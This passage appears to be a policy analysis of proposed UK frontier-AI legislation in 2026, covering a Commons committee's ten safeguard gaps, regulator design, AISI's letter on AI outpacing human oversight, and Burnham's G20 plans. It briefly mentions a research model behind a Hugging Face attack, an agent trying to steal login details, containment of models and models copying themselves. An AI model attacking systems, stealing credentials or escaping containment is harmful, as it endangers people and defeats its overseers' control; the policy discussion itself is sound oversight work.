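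This bill would address the problem of the accountancy firm and the biased recruitment tool, which the Conservative government described in 2024 but did not solve. The foreign developer would have its own duties, and one regulator could trace the fault from the firm back to the model. A law limited to frontier models would help less, because much of the software that sorts job applicants or profiles prisoners is far less advanced than those models.

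### Ten gaps in the safeguards

The business committee took evidence on frontier AI on 13 October. It first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Liam Byrne, a former Labour minister, chairs the committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

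The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee argued that people and businesses will adopt AI only if they trust it. Using estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, it calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure estimates the gain from AI, so it doesn't prove that a safety law would add to growth. It is plausible that one would, especially by increasing trust among small firms that cannot check a model themselves.

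The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The present session opened in May 2026, so ministers would probably have to announce the bill in the middle of 2027. The fullest summary of the proposals, by the lawyers' society SCL, matches most of the ten gaps with a remedy:

| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risks | Ministers set the limits and answer to Parliament for them |
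| No legal power to get access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent check on safety claims | A regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Safeguards apply during development, and the regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| No safety evidence required before release | Mandatory assessments, with independent scrutiny |
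| No duty to report incidents | Mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop unsafe systems | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards, and cooperation with other countries on high-risk releases |
| Unclear liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain and routes to a remedy |
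| Little protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The committee proposed the bill as part of a larger programme that also included a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models and an international convention. Ministers would need to decide how much of this to put in one bill. Adding copyright to the short bill had already delayed it by a year.

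### What the regulator could do

The committee's plan would require developers to let outsiders examine designated systems, which is now voluntary. In 2024 Peter Kyle promised to compel testing before release, but the committee wants the duties to start during development and to apply again whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. That would suit models that companies update every few weeks. The term "meaningful" access is still vague, and a developer might argue that an ordinary connection to the finished model was enough, even if evaluators wanted to test it with the safeguards off.

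Most of the best models come from companies in the United States and China, which the committee described as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". The access duty would therefore work mainly as a condition of doing business in Britain. A company like Anthropic, which kept Mythos 5.1 within the United States, could avoid the duty for that model by not offering it in Britain.

Reporting would cover near misses as well as incidents, whereas the government's AI incident clause lets ministers ask questions only after something has gone wrong. If a developer's agent tried to steal login details and was stopped, the regulator would hear about the attempt and could ask whether other laboratories had seen the same behaviour. But a company cannot report what it has not noticed, as OpenAI's delay over the Hugging Face attack showed, so companies would also need a duty to monitor their agents.

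Companies may also keep quiet if regulators can use their reports to punish them. An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed that regulators be barred from basing penalties on information that companies are legally required to disclose about possible unauthorised activity, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently. The British bill would need a similar rule, particularly for near misses, which outsiders rarely discover.

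The controls on internal use would be the biggest change from earlier proposals, because they would cover research models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A company may also use a model to help build its successor months before customers see either. The committee wants enforceable rules on containment (keeping a model inside the systems where its developer is testing it) and a regulator that can pause the work if containment is inadequate. Like existing powers, a pause would be enforceable only in Britain, so a company might move the work abroad.

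The regulator would also be able to stop a model before an emergency, which existing powers rarely allow. It could delay or prohibit a release, or suspend a service already in use, if the developer could not control the risk. It could start with a short delay, which would be easier to justify than closing a data centre.

This power depends on somebody defining an unacceptable risk. The committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. If ministers left the definition vague, the regulator would also have to choose its own threshold and judge models against it, and a company facing a ban would go to court over the definition. Suspending a model would also achieve little once its developer had published the weights, so the regulator would have to decide before publication.

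### A regulator separate from AISI

The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the rules. It attributed AISI's achievements to "voluntary cooperation, and its access to talent" and said that both needed protection. Company engineers may speak less freely to an institute that can fine their employer, as the Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024.

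The split would also make it harder for a company to claim that politics was behind a decision to block its launch. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, whereas the regulator's independence would be written into an Act. The staff who designed a test would also not have to judge whether their own results justified a ban.

The alternative is to make AISI the statutory body and give it the powers. Sarah Olney, the Liberal Democrat MP, wanted this in 2025. Kyle had planned something in between, a permanent and more independent AISI that he never described as a regulator. Giving AISI the powers would be quicker, since it already has people who know how to test frontier models. A new regulator would need some of the same specialists and might hire them from AISI. Keeping the regulator separate may also not keep AISI's relationships with companies as friendly as the committee hopes. If the regulator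 can ban a model because of AISI's findings, a cautious company lawyer will treat talking to AISI as talking to the regulator.

On balance, the committee's design is better for decisions to stop a model, because a company needs someone impartial to appeal to. It would work only if AISI also had a legal right of access to the models. The regulator would depend on AISI for evidence. If AISI in turn depended on companies for access, the regulator would have little basis for using its strong powers.

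The regulator proposed by the human rights committee would have a much wider remit, from facial recognition to prisons. One Act could probably cover both committees' proposals, but a single regulator would need specialists in discrimination law as well as people who can tell whether a model can copy itself.

### The case against a bill

On 19 November, the day after the business committee reported, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led a Commons debate on emerging AI risks. Lake, who had co-sponsored Sobel's clause, said that AI could help the economy and science but that the rules were not keeping up with the most powerful models, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

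Ministers had answered similar arguments earlier in the year. In April an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the "vast majority" of systems should be regulated at the point of use and that AISI's role was to build evidence about the risks, according to Parallel Parliament. In May another MP asked how ministers would replace voluntary commitments with enforceable standards. The minister cited existing rules at the point of use and the new power over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act, according to Westminster Brief.

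Those answers make sense for a chatbot or a hospital's diagnostic tool, but they do not address the question asked in April about systems still in development, which have no point of use yet.

The companies' main defence before the business committee was that they would not release unsafe models. The lawyers at Brabners raised more practical objections, though mostly to the human rights committee's plan. They reported concern in the technology sector that heavy regulation would stifle innovation, because developers keep updating their products and never release a final version. An assessment made in March may no longer match the system in use by June. The business committee proposes reassessing models after material changes, but companies and regulators would argue about which changes are material, and each reassessment could delay an update that fixed a security flaw.

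Brabners also doubted that one regulator could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. That criticism is fair for a regulator of all AI, but weaker for one that supervises perhaps a dozen developers, whose models raise similar questions wherever people use them.

Sceptics also fear that a law would protect the largest companies from competition. In a November 2024 debate, a member of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee said that innovation and competition should guide any AI legislation, and warned against policies that limited open-source development or shut out smaller companies (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). But the committee had also called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models, provided they were proportionate. The worry about competition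 is a reason to define the covered companies narrowly, which the business committee's word "designated" allows.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows how large the dangers are. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A government that legislates now might guard against the wrong ones. This objection applies least to the access and reporting duties in the business committee's plan, since their purpose is to find out what the risks are. It applies most to the power to halt training, because a mistaken pause could cost a company a great deal.

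On 10 November 2026 the Australian government proposed mandatory safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies operating there, with independent evaluation, prompt incident reporting and a new regulator, according to Piper Alderman. Patrick Vallance had argued in February 2025 that it was pointless for one country to have rules entirely of its own. That is a weaker objection to a British law if other countries write similar rules, although Australia has no leading frontier developer to drive away.

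### The letter from AISI

On Sunday 29 November AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He received the letter the day before he was due to give evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other select committees, and he read parts of it to them. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of their exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, and AISI posted the letter the same day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

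The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, which could cause significant harm.

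They were more definite about safeguards, writing that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

That report also attributes to the letter the claim that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this in his own words after he has finished quoting, and it is more confident than anything he read out. The passages he quoted give no date or probability, and they support preparing for a loss of control more than predicting one. The people who wrote them have tested more unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies.

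The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions made the subject more urgent for Burnham, but it is weaker evidence for an AI bill. Officials took services offline as a precaution and Burnham blamed AI tools, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Nobody had established who was responsible. If the attackers used a frontier model, better testing of its safeguards might have made the attack harder. If they used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the proposed regulator could have done nothing about it by the time of the attack.

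### What Burnham told the Liaison Committee

Burnham had not made AI a priority on taking office. He admitted to MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to give the AI minister a place in the cabinet, but said he was now extremely relieved that he had. The Financial Times described the issue as "largely peripheral" for him in July, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. By 22 September he was saying that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

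On 30 November he gave MPs four principles for that agreement:

1. People keep control at every level. AI does what they want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents rapidly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, and might work inside the laboratories.
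4. AI serves good purposes, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

Byrne told Burnham that these principles echoed his committee's report. They do, since control, incident reporting and independent checks are all among the ten gaps. Burnham left out the means of enforcing them. His second and third principles describe how developers should behave, but they do not include a body that can stop developers who fail to do so, as the committee's report does.

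Byrne then asked whether the companies would accept the principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham said he had been talking to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there had told him intervention was needed. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday.

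Amodei's public position supports him. In a November essay, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation, including risk assessments, testing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. On the day of the hearing, he said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. No law required the delay, so it counts in favour of voluntary restraint, but Anthropic also chose its length and can end it at any time.

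### International agreement before a British law

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when he hosts their summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. Before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street.

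At home, Burnham relied on the new AI Cabinet Committee and the Cyber Bill. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reported plans for "new cybersecurity reviews and legislation", which is not the same as an AI bill. The companies' cooperation with AISI remains voluntary. Burnham asked them to be transparent and to work with the institute, but did not propose to require either.

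Burnham set no date for an AI bill and did not adopt the committee's proposal for one in the next session, but he did not rule out a bill. Reuters had reported that morning that he acknowledged the existing approach might not always be enough as AI develops (Smout and Piper, *UK PM Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI*). Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement "before introducing dedicated domestic legislation". That wording is compatible with a bill in 2028 or with no bill at all.

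There is a reasonable case for this order. Unlike a British Act, an agreement that included the United States and China could influence the laboratories that make most frontier models. The week before, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had called for more international cooperation on testing new models. Britain also has something to offer, since AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press.

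The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. For the G20 to adopt the compact, he would have to change his mind or the compact would have to be mild enough for him to sign. Burnham would also be asking other governments to insist on independent checks that British law does not require.

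Waiting until after the Manchester summit to introduce a bill would also leave ministers about 20 months to pass it before the latest possible date for a general election, in August 2029. The business committee had supported an international convention and asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, but it had said that seeking agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

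Neither committee appears to have received a formal reply by 4 December. The government's answer to the human rights committee was due on 14 November, but Brabners still described it as forthcoming three days later. The business committee published its report on 18 November, so ministers had until about 18 January 2027 to respond.
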